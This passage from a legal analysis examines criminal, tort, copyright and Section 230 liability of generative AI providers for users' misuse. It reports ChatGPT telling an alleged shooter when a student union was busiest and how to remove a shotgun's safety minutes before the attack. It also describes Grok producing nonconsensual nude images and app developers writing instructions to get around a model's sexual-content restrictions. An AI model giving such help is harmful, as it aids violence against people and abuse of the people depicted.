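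| The model makes only artistic, unrealistic pictures | Some risk remains, because the provider cannot tell which users intend to spread them |
| The provider operates outside Germany | Little protection, because German law can reach CSAM offences committed abroad by foreigners |
| The service stores prompts and pictures | No liability until the provider actually knows of the CSAM; it must then remove or block it without delay |
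| Users can share results through the service | Knowingly allowing this may be aiding the distribution of CSAM |
| The provider sells users' histories | If it knows they contain CSAM, it may be a principal in distributing it |

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise developers to host their models rather than release them for download, because a host can update the filters, remove material or shut the service down. But a host is also more likely to learn of specific crimes, and then has to act on what it learns. The researchers answer that a developer may know about the risk anyway, from its own expertise and from public reports. That seems right for the general risk, but it is less convincing for a particular user's crimes, which the developer of a downloaded model will almost never hear about.

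German courts also limit accessory liability in a way that may protect ordinary providers. They generally do not treat someone who supplies an everyday product or service as an accessory if the supplier merely thinks it possible that the customer will commit a crime. The exception is when the risk is so high that the supplier has in effect chosen to help someone obviously inclined to crime. A court might well find that someone who fine-tunes a model for child nudity is an accessory but the developer of a general image model is not.

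No court has tested these conclusions, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against the provider of a generative model. As a reason to take the risk seriously, they cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of the internet provider CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers had used the service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction, but legislation didn't clarify providers' position until 2007.

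### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Prosecutors have charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder. On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI because Ikner had used its chatbot, ChatGPT, before the attack.

The evidence in Ikner's case includes more than 200 AI messages, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). He asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT answered 11:30 to 1:30 on weekdays, according to ClickOrlando's *Watch police open fire on accused FSU shooter* (2026). He also asked how many victims it takes to attract media attention, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*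 (2026). In the last exchange, three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun, according to logs described in WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*. ChatGPT explained how and offered to tailor the answer if he had a different model of shotgun.

Uthmeier's theory relies on Florida's rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is a principal if someone commits or attempts it. He said at a press conference that the chatbot would face a charge as "a principal in first-degree murder" if it were a person (Law360, *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, 2026). He called the question of a language model's criminality "uncharted territory".

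According to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the Florida Attorney General's Office subpoenaed all of OpenAI's policies and internal training material from March 2024 to 17 April 2026 on users' threats to harm others or themselves, cooperating with police and reporting crimes. It also asked for charts of OpenAI's leadership on three dates, a list of the employees working on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting. The published list does not mention safety tests or internal warnings, which would be the most direct evidence of what executives knew. The office may be starting with names and policies to find out whom to question.

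OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesperson, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available on the internet and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She added that after the shooting OpenAI identified an account it believed belonged to the suspect and gave the information to police.

The investigation was still open in September 2026, and Uthmeier had announced no charges against OpenAI or its employees. He had widened it in April to cover the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. The suspect in that case allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot (The Capitolist, *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes*, 2026). Ikner's trial has been postponed from October 2026 to June 2027 (Chaney, *Campus community waiting for closure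 after another FSU shooting trial delay*, 2026). In a separate civil suit against OpenAI, Florida asked the court in late September to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards (Wheatley, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*, 2026).

### Would the Florida theory work?

A prosecutor would first have to prove that someone committed the murders. This does not strictly require convicting Ikner, but it is hard to imagine a jury convicting OpenAI of helping with a crime that the state had not yet proved against him.

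An accessory must also have given some help, though it need not be large or indispensable. OpenAI's point that the information was public is therefore weaker than it sounds. A friend who reads out a bus timetable to a man on his way to commit a murder has helped him, even if the timetable is posted at every stop. The answer about the student union's lunchtime hours is much like the timetable. The shotgun answer is closer to hands-on help, because it came when Ikner apparently needed it and had little time to look elsewhere. OpenAI's computers generated both answers, so a court could plausibly treat them as the company's own acts.

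Intent is a serious problem for the theory. Florida's standard jury instruction requires the accessory to have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". In the Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill*, a defence attorney argues that a person who gave ChatGPT's answers would be an accomplice, because the shooter had made his intentions clear. A jury could infer intent if a person had read the whole conversation and then explained the safety catch. But that inference depends on someone having read and understood the messages, and nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI had seen them before the shooting.

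Under American law, a company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The rule attributes the employee's guilty mind to the company, so at least one employee must have had one. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. If one reviewer had seen the questions about school shooters and another had seen those about the student union, a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knew about both. Courts have been much more reluctant to find that a company had a criminal intent when no single employee had it.

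If a prosecutor treated the model as an employee and inferred the company's intent from its answers, those answers would be weak evidence that anyone wanted a murder. ChatGPT would presumably give the same hours to a student hoping to avoid the lunch queue. The best argument for this approach is that OpenAI trained ChatGPT, decided which questions it should refuse and earned money from its use, so its answers carry out the company's choices. But if the law does not recognise an intent in the model, there is also no intent to transfer to the company.

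ChatGPT's answers could still be useful evidence about people at OpenAI. Suppose the company's testers had seen ChatGPT help with similar plans, and executives had read the results and released it unchanged. The Florida logs would then confirm a risk that those executives had known about. Ramsden (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers*, suggests that the subpoena is meant to obtain this kind of record. She compares it with evidence in a New Mexico civil case, where a jury found Meta liable after hearing about repeated warnings over harm to children. She thinks that consciously ignoring clear risks could be enough for criminal liability, but that is recklessness, and Florida's instruction on accessories requires more.

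Uthmeier's statements have the same gap. He has said he will look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and that people should be held accountable if they knew such events "might take place" and carried on for profit. Knowing that something might happen is recklessness at most, and failing to do what one should have done can be only negligence. A charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence would fit these facts better, because Florida courts understand it as reckless disregard for human life. But prosecutors would then be accusing OpenAI of causing the deaths itself, and the company would reply that Ikner's decision to shoot broke the chain of causation.

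In a Canadian case, the provider came closer to actual knowledge. Michigan Public describes an attack in British Columbia in February 2026 that killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the alleged attacker's account months earlier, after its systems flagged the user's posts. Some alarmed staff considered calling the police, but the company decided against it. People at OpenAI therefore knew about a particular user, while the public record in the Florida case doesn't show such knowledge. But banning the user was the opposite of helping, and the user returned by opening a second account. Failing to warn the police may support a civil claim, but it is not normally complicity unless the law imposes a duty to act.

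In September, Uthmeier proposed a law that would let Florida prosecute companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. His office did not specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove, and the current theory is weakest on that point. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, legislators will not consider the proposal before March unless someone calls a special session.

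### Cases that have reached providers elsewhere

French prosecutors have an easier standard to meet. Under article 121-7 of the French Penal Code, an accomplice is someone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit an offence, and companies can be criminally liable for what their leaders or representatives do on their behalf. The Paris prosecutor's office began investigating X in 2025 over its recommendation algorithm. It later extended the inquiry to Grok over sexual deepfakes and posts denying the Holocaust. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM. On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices, and prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. X has rejected the accusations as political. The investigation was preliminary at the time of the search, and prosecutors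 had charged nobody.

Under the French rule, what Musk and other leaders knew after 28 December would matter more than whether they wanted anyone to make CSAM. They could cite the filters and restrictions xAI introduced in January as evidence that they were trying to stop it. Prosecutors would probably focus on the days before those measures, when the service was still producing the pictures.

In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The app's users exchanged messages, many of them sexual, with invented characters. Investigators had sampled 12,495 conversations from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 as obscene. The developers had built the app on an existing language model, and the court found that they had written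 instructions to get around that model's restrictions on sexual content.

The Shanghai court treated the developers as principals, so it did not need to ask whether they had helped their users commit a crime. The developers had also deliberately written those instructions, which gave the court direct evidence of intent. Florida does not appear to have such evidence against OpenAI. The defence argued that the developers only wanted the characters to seem more lifelike and that the users had steered the conversations. A higher court in Shanghai heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned without a decision.

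## When must a provider pay for helping a requester's civil wrong?

A civil wrong, or tort, is conduct for which the victim can claim money, such as an assault or an invasion of privacy. A provider may have to pay for helping with one even if no prosecutor could convict it, since the victim needs less proof. In American courts, the general law of aiding and abetting covers most harm to people. Copyright has its own rule, which the Supreme Court narrowed sharply in March 2026. Under either set of rules, the provider of a general assistant will rarely have to pay for what a user does, but the operator of an app for undressing women in photographs probably will.

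Both sets of rules can apply to a single picture. A woman who takes a selfie normally owns the copyright in it. If a man uses a model to make her appear nude in that selfie and posts the result, he has invaded her privacy and probably infringed her copyright too. She would have to register the copyright before suing for infringement in the United States. If a friend took the photograph, the friend probably owns the copyright.

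### The burglar's bookkeeper

The general rule comes from section 876(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow. A person is liable for harm that someone else causes if they know the other person's conduct is a breach of duty and give it "substantial assistance or encouragement."

The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch killed Michael Halberstam, a Washington doctor, while burgling his house. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there and said she knew nothing about the burglaries. But for years she had seen Welch go out in the evenings and return with antiques and silver, some of which he melted down in the garage. She typed letters to his buyers and kept accounts that recorded sales but no purchases. A federal appeals court held her liable for the killing, reasoning that she knew she was helping with some kind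 of theft and that violence is a foreseeable result of burglary.

The court required that someone committed a wrong that caused an injury, that the helper was generally aware of playing a part in illegal or wrongful activity, and that the helper knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether the help was substantial, the court looked at six factors: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship to the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

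Hamilton had to pay for a death she had not known about. Similarly, if a provider knowingly helped a man write harassing messages to his former wife, and he later attacked her, the provider might be liable for the attack as well as for the messages.

### Nightclubs and gun dealers

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of *Halberstam*. That reading could make almost any large company liable, because they all know that some customers do wrong. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute that Congress modelled on *Halberstam*. The family argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it.

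The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It said aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The platforms had given the group the same service as everyone else, including recommendation algorithms that worked the same way for any content, and had then mostly stood by. The family had not tied the platforms to the nightclub attack itself. The Court also said that a defendant who helps a great deal can be liable on weaker proof of knowledge, while one who helps less can be liable only on stronger proof.

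*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) applied similar reasoning to goods. Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and kept supplying them through distributors. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, mainly because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with. It considered their failure to supervise dealers more strictly to be indifference at most. Mexico also complained that some guns had Spanish names and designs that appealed to cartels, but the Court said they appealed to many lawful buyers too.

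Neither decision would protect a seller like the morphine company in *Direct Sales*, which the Court treated in both cases as an example of a supplier that takes part in a buyer's wrongdoing.

Victims of generative misuse will usually sue under state law, and state courts don't have to follow either decision on such claims. The text of section 876(b) requires knowledge and does not mention a wish to help. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court held that the helper must actually know of the specific wrong. That test is demanding, but a well-documented complaint to a provider might satisfy it.

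### Copyright before 2026

The Copyright Act does not say when one person is liable for another's infringement, so judges worked out a rule, called contributory infringement. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* traces it to a 1911 case about a silent film of *Ben-Hur*. The Supreme Court held the film's producer liable for showings in theatres because the producer had advertised the film for that use.

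In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony, the maker of the Betamax video recorder, because customers were recording television programmes. Sony won by five votes to four. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law and held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful use. Recording a programme to watch later was lawful. Some broadcasters did not object to it, and the children's presenter Mr Rogers testified in favour of it.

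Grokster, a file-sharing company, relied on this rule two decades later. People could use its software to share lawful files but mostly used it for pirated music. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that a company that promotes its product for infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product also has lawful uses. This basis for liability is called inducement. The Court relied on three kinds of evidence. Grokster and a similar company had courted former users of Napster, an earlier service that lawsuits had shut down. Neither had tried to build a filter, and both earned more advertising revenue as use of their software grew. The Court added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

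Meanwhile, lower courts applied a broader test, under which a company was liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. In practice, a company that ignored a specific complaint was likely to be held liable.

### *Cox v. Sony*

That broader test led to a $1 billion verdict against Cox Communications, an internet provider. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices identifying connections used to share music illegally. Cox's 13-step policy began with polite warnings and could end with disconnection. Over the two years it disconnected 32 customers for repeat infringement and, Ochoa notes, hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The jury awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 songs and recordings. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had kept serving customers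 it knew would infringe again.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts, or that it supplied a service "tailored to" infringement, which the Court defined as one without substantial lawful uses. Cox had done neither, because it had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and internet access has many lawful uses.

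Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to those two routes. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third, using the standard from *Taamneh*. In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent when a company provides help knowing that it is substantially certain to lead to a wrong. Cox did not know enough to support that inference. It could learn from a notice that someone had used a household's connection to infringe, but not whether that person was the customer, a teenager or a neighbour with the password. Some connections served whole hospitals and university residences.

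### The first AI cases after *Cox*

Copyright owners suing AI companies had often argued that the companies were also liable for infringement by users, for example when a chatbot reproduced a newspaper article on request. Many soon dropped the argument. *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) explains that these claims generally rested on knowledge and material contribution, the test the Supreme Court had just rejected in *Cox*. Concord and other music publishers also withdrew theirs against Anthropic. They gave no reason, but McKool Smith, a law firm that tracks the litigation, thinks *Cox* was probably the reason.

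Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that in August Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the news publishers' material-contribution claims against OpenAI and Microsoft over users' infringement. The publishers had already agreed to give up the claims against OpenAI, so he did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. He also refused to let them add a claim that Microsoft tailored its computing platform to infringement by OpenAI, because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints so late.

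Film studios have done better against MiniMax, a Chinese company whose Hailuo AI service makes short videos from prompts. On 22 May 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. proceed with their claims. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), he found that advertising the service with the studios' characters was enough to allege inducement. Offit Kurman, another law firm, describes sponsored tutorials that taught users to make videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". MiniMax has since argued that Disney accepted its terms of use by testing the service before the lawsuit, and so must cover MiniMax's losses. If that argument succeeded, victims who test a tool to gather evidence would risk having to cover the provider's losses.

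The result of a similar case against the image company Midjourney will be more informative, because the parties dispute how Midjourney marketed its service. Midjourney says there is no evidence that it displayed the studios' characters or encouraged users to make them (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Midjourney filed its final brief on this in August.

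A third case, *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, concerns the "tailored" route. Authors alleged that the chip company gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA answered that its toolkit for building language models had many lawful uses. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* reports that the judge looked at the scripts rather than the whole toolkit, and found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use. This ruling and the one against MiniMax both came before trial, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

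### Three providers

The *Halberstam* factors give quite different results for a general assistant, an image tool that its provider markets for "spicy" output, and an app that only makes fake nude images of real people.

| Factor | General assistant | "Spicy" image tool | Undressing app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the wrong | Varies, from copied articles to threats | Sexual images of real people; many other uses are lawful | Sexual images of real people, mostly without consent |
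| Amount of help | From a single fact to a finished text | The finished picture | The finished picture |
| Presence | Software responds; staff rarely look | The same | The same |
| Relationship | One user among millions | A customer whom the adult feature may have attracted | A customer who came to undress someone |
| State of mind | General knowledge that misuse occurs | Depends on the advertising and on internal reports | Wants the business that the misuse brings |
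| Duration | Often one conversation | Often repeated | Often repeated |

The provider of a general assistant would usually escape liability under both sets of rules. Suppose a man uses the assistant to write threatening messages to his former wife. The provider has helped him substantially, but it offers everyone the same service and knows only that some users write threats. If the woman sends the provider the messages, and a reviewer finds the account that produced them but the provider leaves it open, she would have a serious claim under section 876(b) for later messages, because the provider then knows the user, the victim and the wrong. Similar knowledge of a copyright infringement would probably not be enough for liability, because *Cox* requires inducement or a service tailored to infringement.

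The image tool is the closest case. Its "spicy" setting can make lawful pictures of invented adults, so advertising it does not by itself encourage anyone to undress a real person. The gun makers' answer to Mexico also works here, since a feature can attract wrongdoers without being designed for them. The provider's position would be much weaker if its advertisements showed recognisable celebrities undressed or invited users to upload a photograph of someone they know. That would resemble MiniMax's alleged use of the studios' characters. Two state attorneys general allege that xAI built Grok's "spicy" mode to produce nudity. A victim suing xAI for aiding a wrong would also need to show that it encouraged nudes of real people without their consent, or that it knew particular users were making them and kept helping those users. Without such evidence, the image tool's provider would probably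 not be liable as a helper.

An undressing app would probably be liable under both sets of rules. Its operator carries out nearly all of the wrong and seeks out customers who want it done, so a court could find culpable participation even without knowing which user targeted which victim. For copyright, inducement is the better route, because advertisements that tell customers to upload other people's photographs encourage them to copy and alter those photographs. Tailoring is harder to prove, because under *Sony* a product only has to be capable of substantial lawful use. The operator could point to adults who upload pictures of themselves, though a court might well doubt that many do. If a company put an "undress" button inside an ordinary photo editor, a victim could use the argument from *Nazemian* and challenge only the button.

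### Does a provider still have to act on complaints?

Justice Sotomayor warned that after *Cox*, internet providers have little reason to act against infringement, whatever they know about their users. A 1998 statute had protected them from damages if, among other things, they adopted and reasonably carried out a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. That protection is worth much less to a company that would not be liable anyway. A provider of a generative model could likewise decide that, if knowing about misuse does not make it liable, its cheapest policy is to advertise carefully and not read complaints.

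Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, defend the *Cox* decision. They argue that Congress never meant the 1998 statute to define liability, and that a power company is not responsible for a pirate's use of its electricity even if he announces his plans. But they accept that the liability of companies that host content is unsettled. Early rulings on notices differ. In a photographer's case against Twitter, now X, a judge distinguished *Cox* because Twitter had allegedly ignored more than 100 notices about specific pictures, whereas Cox had at least sent warnings. *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a ruling that eBay did not induce infringement by knowingly leaving listings for infringing karaoke machines on its site.

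If other judges follow the Twitter ruling, providers will have a reason to respond to complaints, but perhaps no reason to respond well. Cox, for example, received credit for discouraging infringement even though it disconnected only 32 customers in two years.

Providers can still be liable under other rules. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a company that keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark is liable for the resulting harm. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to challenge that rule. The Court in *Cox* also did not change vicarious liability, which applies when a company can control the infringement and profits directly from it, even without knowing about it. Cox avoided that liability because customers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. A provider that charged extra for generating images that undress real people would lose that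 defence.

For generative models, the best reply to Sotomayor's worry is that they differ from an internet connection. Cox carried data between other people's computers and could not tell who in a house was using the connection. A provider that hosts a model has the account, the prompt and the photograph, and makes the picture on its own computers. After a complaint, it can block further requests for pictures of the same woman, while Cox could only cut off a whole household. The studios suing MiniMax add that its videos contained costumes and backgrounds that the user's prompt had not specified.

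These differences matter a lot under section 876(b), because the amount of help is one of the *Halberstam* factors and, under *Taamneh*, substantial help can make up for weaker proof of knowledge. They matter less under *Cox*, where a provider that contributes a lot is still not liable for its users' infringement unless it induces the infringement or tailors its service to it. A copyright owner relying on the provider's part in making the picture would do better to argue that the provider itself infringed the copyright.

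## Does the law treat an output as the requester's act or the provider's?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a hit song and it prints them. If the user made that copy, the songwriter can hold the chatbot's provider liable only for helping, which has been very hard since *Cox v. Sony*. If the provider made the copy, the songwriter can sue it directly, and American copyright law holds people liable for their own copying even when they did not know it was unlawful.

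Outside copyright, the answer can matter even more because it can affect whether the provider is immune from a claim. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US statute, protects internet companies from most claims over what other people say through their services, but not from claims over what they say themselves. A provider that created an output may therefore have no immunity, though the victim must still prove whatever fault the claim requires. The requester may also be liable, since one output can be the act of both.

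### Who is an "information content provider"?

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, he is the content provider, and the neighbour cannot sue Facebook's owner, Meta, for publishing it. But the words "in part" mean that one piece of information can have two content providers. To keep its immunity for a picture that a user requested, xAI would therefore have to show that it did not help to create or develop the picture.

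Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it does not stop a prosecution under the Take It Down Act or a copyright suit. It does override conflicting state laws, including criminal ones, so OpenAI could raise it as a defense if Florida brought charges. Appeals courts disagree about whether the intellectual property exception covers state claims over the commercial use of someone's face. The Third Circuit treats these claims as intellectual property, while the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, limits the exception to federal intellectual property claims.

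Courts ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, because a literal reading of "in part" would leave almost nobody protected. Even a website that offers an empty text box helps to develop what people type there. In the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them on the answers. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the site's questions and matching, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law, but did protect the site from liability for what users wrote in an open comments box. The court also gave the example of an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting. The editor is responsible for the resulting libel because the message was harmless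 before the edit.

Undressing someone in a photograph resembles that edit, because it turns an innocent picture into an unlawful one. However, Grok acted on a user's request, while the editor acted unasked. xAI's best argument is that the user chose both things that make the picture unlawful, a real woman and nudity, and that the model only carried out the instruction. But there is no nude image to publish until the model has run, and the model supplies the body and the realism that lead people to believe the image. A court applying *Roommates.com* would probably find a material contribution.

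### The dispute over generated output

People who argue that Section 230 should protect generated output can cite earlier rulings on software that did more than pass messages along. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's search results ran together text from two neighbouring court cases, making a man who had sued over something else appear to be involved in a case of indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google. Yelp likewise kept its immunity for star ratings that its software calculated from customers' reviews. They can argue that a chatbot also rearranges other people's information, since the prompt comes from the user and the training data mostly comes from strangers.

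The argument that a chatbot only reassembles other people's words works much better for a summary than for an invention. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, by a lawyer who represents a plaintiff suing Google, says the argument should fail if the false statement did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. The article adds that people also build sentences from words they have seen before, and nobody thinks this excuses them from libel. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* treats neither the user nor the chatbot as the sole speaker. But a company loses its immunity if it is even partly responsible for the content, so shared authorship does not help the provider much.

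Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect OpenAI for what ChatGPT generates. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a hearing. He said that generated content goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", though neither his remark nor Cox's binds a court.

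The line between developing content and arranging it was unclear before chatbots. In a case about the data broker LiveRamp, a court held that the company was a content provider for the dossiers on people that it compiled and sold. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, objects to the court's statement that a company loses immunity when it "shapes" content. His objection is reasonable, because nearly every website shapes what users post, if only by ranking it. The provider of a generative model has a weaker claim to immunity, since it generates the sentences or pixels itself.

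*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) argues that the answer depends on the technical details of each system, and warns courts to consider which designs their rulings will encourage. For example, if providers keep immunity only when their systems quote sources word for word, they have a reason to build chatbots that quote. That might reduce invented accusations, but it would not stop the chatbots from quoting bomb-making instructions.

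### American rulings so far

In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had lost money in an investment scam sued Meta over the advertisements that drew them in. They alleged that one of Meta's tools automatically chose the format of each advertisement and that another, Advantage+ Creative, generated text and images for it. Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything false. In 2026, a federal judge in California answered that a service may structure its users' information but may not "create the information itself". The judge let claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud go ahead (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*).

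Losing immunity did not make Meta the fraudster. One of the surviving claims was still for helping with someone else's fraud, which again raises the difficulty of proving knowledge. The law firm Katten notes in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that the ruling came before trial and does not bind other courts. Goldman's June post on the litigation, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), says in its headline that the plaintiffs "lose anyway".

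Using a model to remove content is different from using one to create it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a judge in the same federal district held that a website keeps its Section 230 immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate users' posts.

Google did not raise Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss a libel suit by the activist Robby Starbuck. He alleges that Google's chatbots produced 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor, and cited sources that did not exist. Google argued that he had not adequately alleged publication, damages or "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true. For the purposes of its motion, Google accepted that an AI output can be defamatory. In *Starbuck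 v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments on 24 July and let the case continue.

Google may still raise immunity, but it is a strange defence to leave out if it could end the case. Perhaps Google saw that it would have trouble naming another content provider, since Starbuck says the accusations were invented from nothing. Misuse cases are harder on this point, because a requester wanted the unlawful output and asked for it.

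OpenAI won an earlier libel case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), without needing immunity. According to a summary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a Georgia court held that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had not been careless. A warning can keep readers from believing a false statement, but it does much less for a woman whose colleagues are looking at a fake nude of her.

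No American appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's output. A proposed class action over Grok's deepfakes could lead to a ruling. A federal judge in California has refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Some plaintiffs try to avoid the issue by suing over the product's design rather than its output.

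### Whose speech is it?

xAI has a reason to call outputs the user's work in one court and its own speech in another. In 2026 it sued to block a Minnesota law against tools that undress people in pictures, relying on the First Amendment. Its complaint calls Grok's output "images and videos that users create". Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) uses that phrase against the company, arguing that if users create the pictures, xAI has no speech of its own for the Constitution to protect.

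The state's argument could hurt victims who sue xAI for damages. The state says in its brief that Grok only facilitates users' content, and cites *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), which gave a website immunity under Section 230. xAI could quote the same passage against those victims. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff told MPR News (2026) that it is unsettled whether the speech rights in an output belong to the company, the person prompting or the person receiving it. Different legal tests could give different answers, but a company that says users create the pictures will find it awkward to claim them as its own expression.

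### Who makes the copy?

Section 230 does not block copyright claims, but copyright owners do have to show that the defendant made the copy. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a critic of Scientology posted the church's writings to an online discussion group, and the computers of Netcom, an internet provider, copied them automatically. The judge held that direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", and that Netcom's automatic copying did not meet this test. Lawyers call this the volitional-conduct requirement, but it is mostly about who caused the copying, and a defendant can meet it without meaning to infringe.

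Later courts have often compared such services to a photocopier. If a customer copies a book on a shop's machine, the customer makes the copy, but if an employee copies it at the customer's request, the shop does. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record programmes on its servers. The Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. In his dissent in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a video-on-demand service also responds automatically to a customer's click but, unlike the photocopier's owner, chooses the content on offer.

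A generative model responds automatically, like a photocopier, but the user does not supply the work being copied. Any copy of a song comes from the training data, which the developer chose. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit said that a copyright owner can show volition if the defendant exercised control beyond the general running of its website, selected the material, or instigated the copying. A user who names a song has instigated the copy. It is much less clear whether the developer selected the song, because the developer may have gathered billions of pages without noticing the one that contained it. A court that required a choice of the particular work would probably side with the provider, but a court that looked at who supplied the content would not.

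If the user asks for a cartoon plumber and gets Nintendo's Mario, it is much harder to say that the user caused the copying. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026), a computer scientist's work rather than a legal analysis, offers a test for whether the user did. The test is whether the same user, with the same knowledge, would still get a copy from a model trained on the same data without the copyrighted work and anything derived from it. If so, the user caused the copying, for example by pasting in the text and asking the model to repeat it. Otherwise, the copying came from training.

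Cohen makes this precise with two probabilities, β and κ. A training method passes if every user whose chance of copying is at most β with the imaginary model has a chance of at most κ with the real one. A careful user can then rely on the real model too. A provider that met this standard with a low κ would have good grounds to blame the user if copying occurred. The standard would be difficult to meet because Cohen's method requires the developer to know which works in the training data derive from which others.

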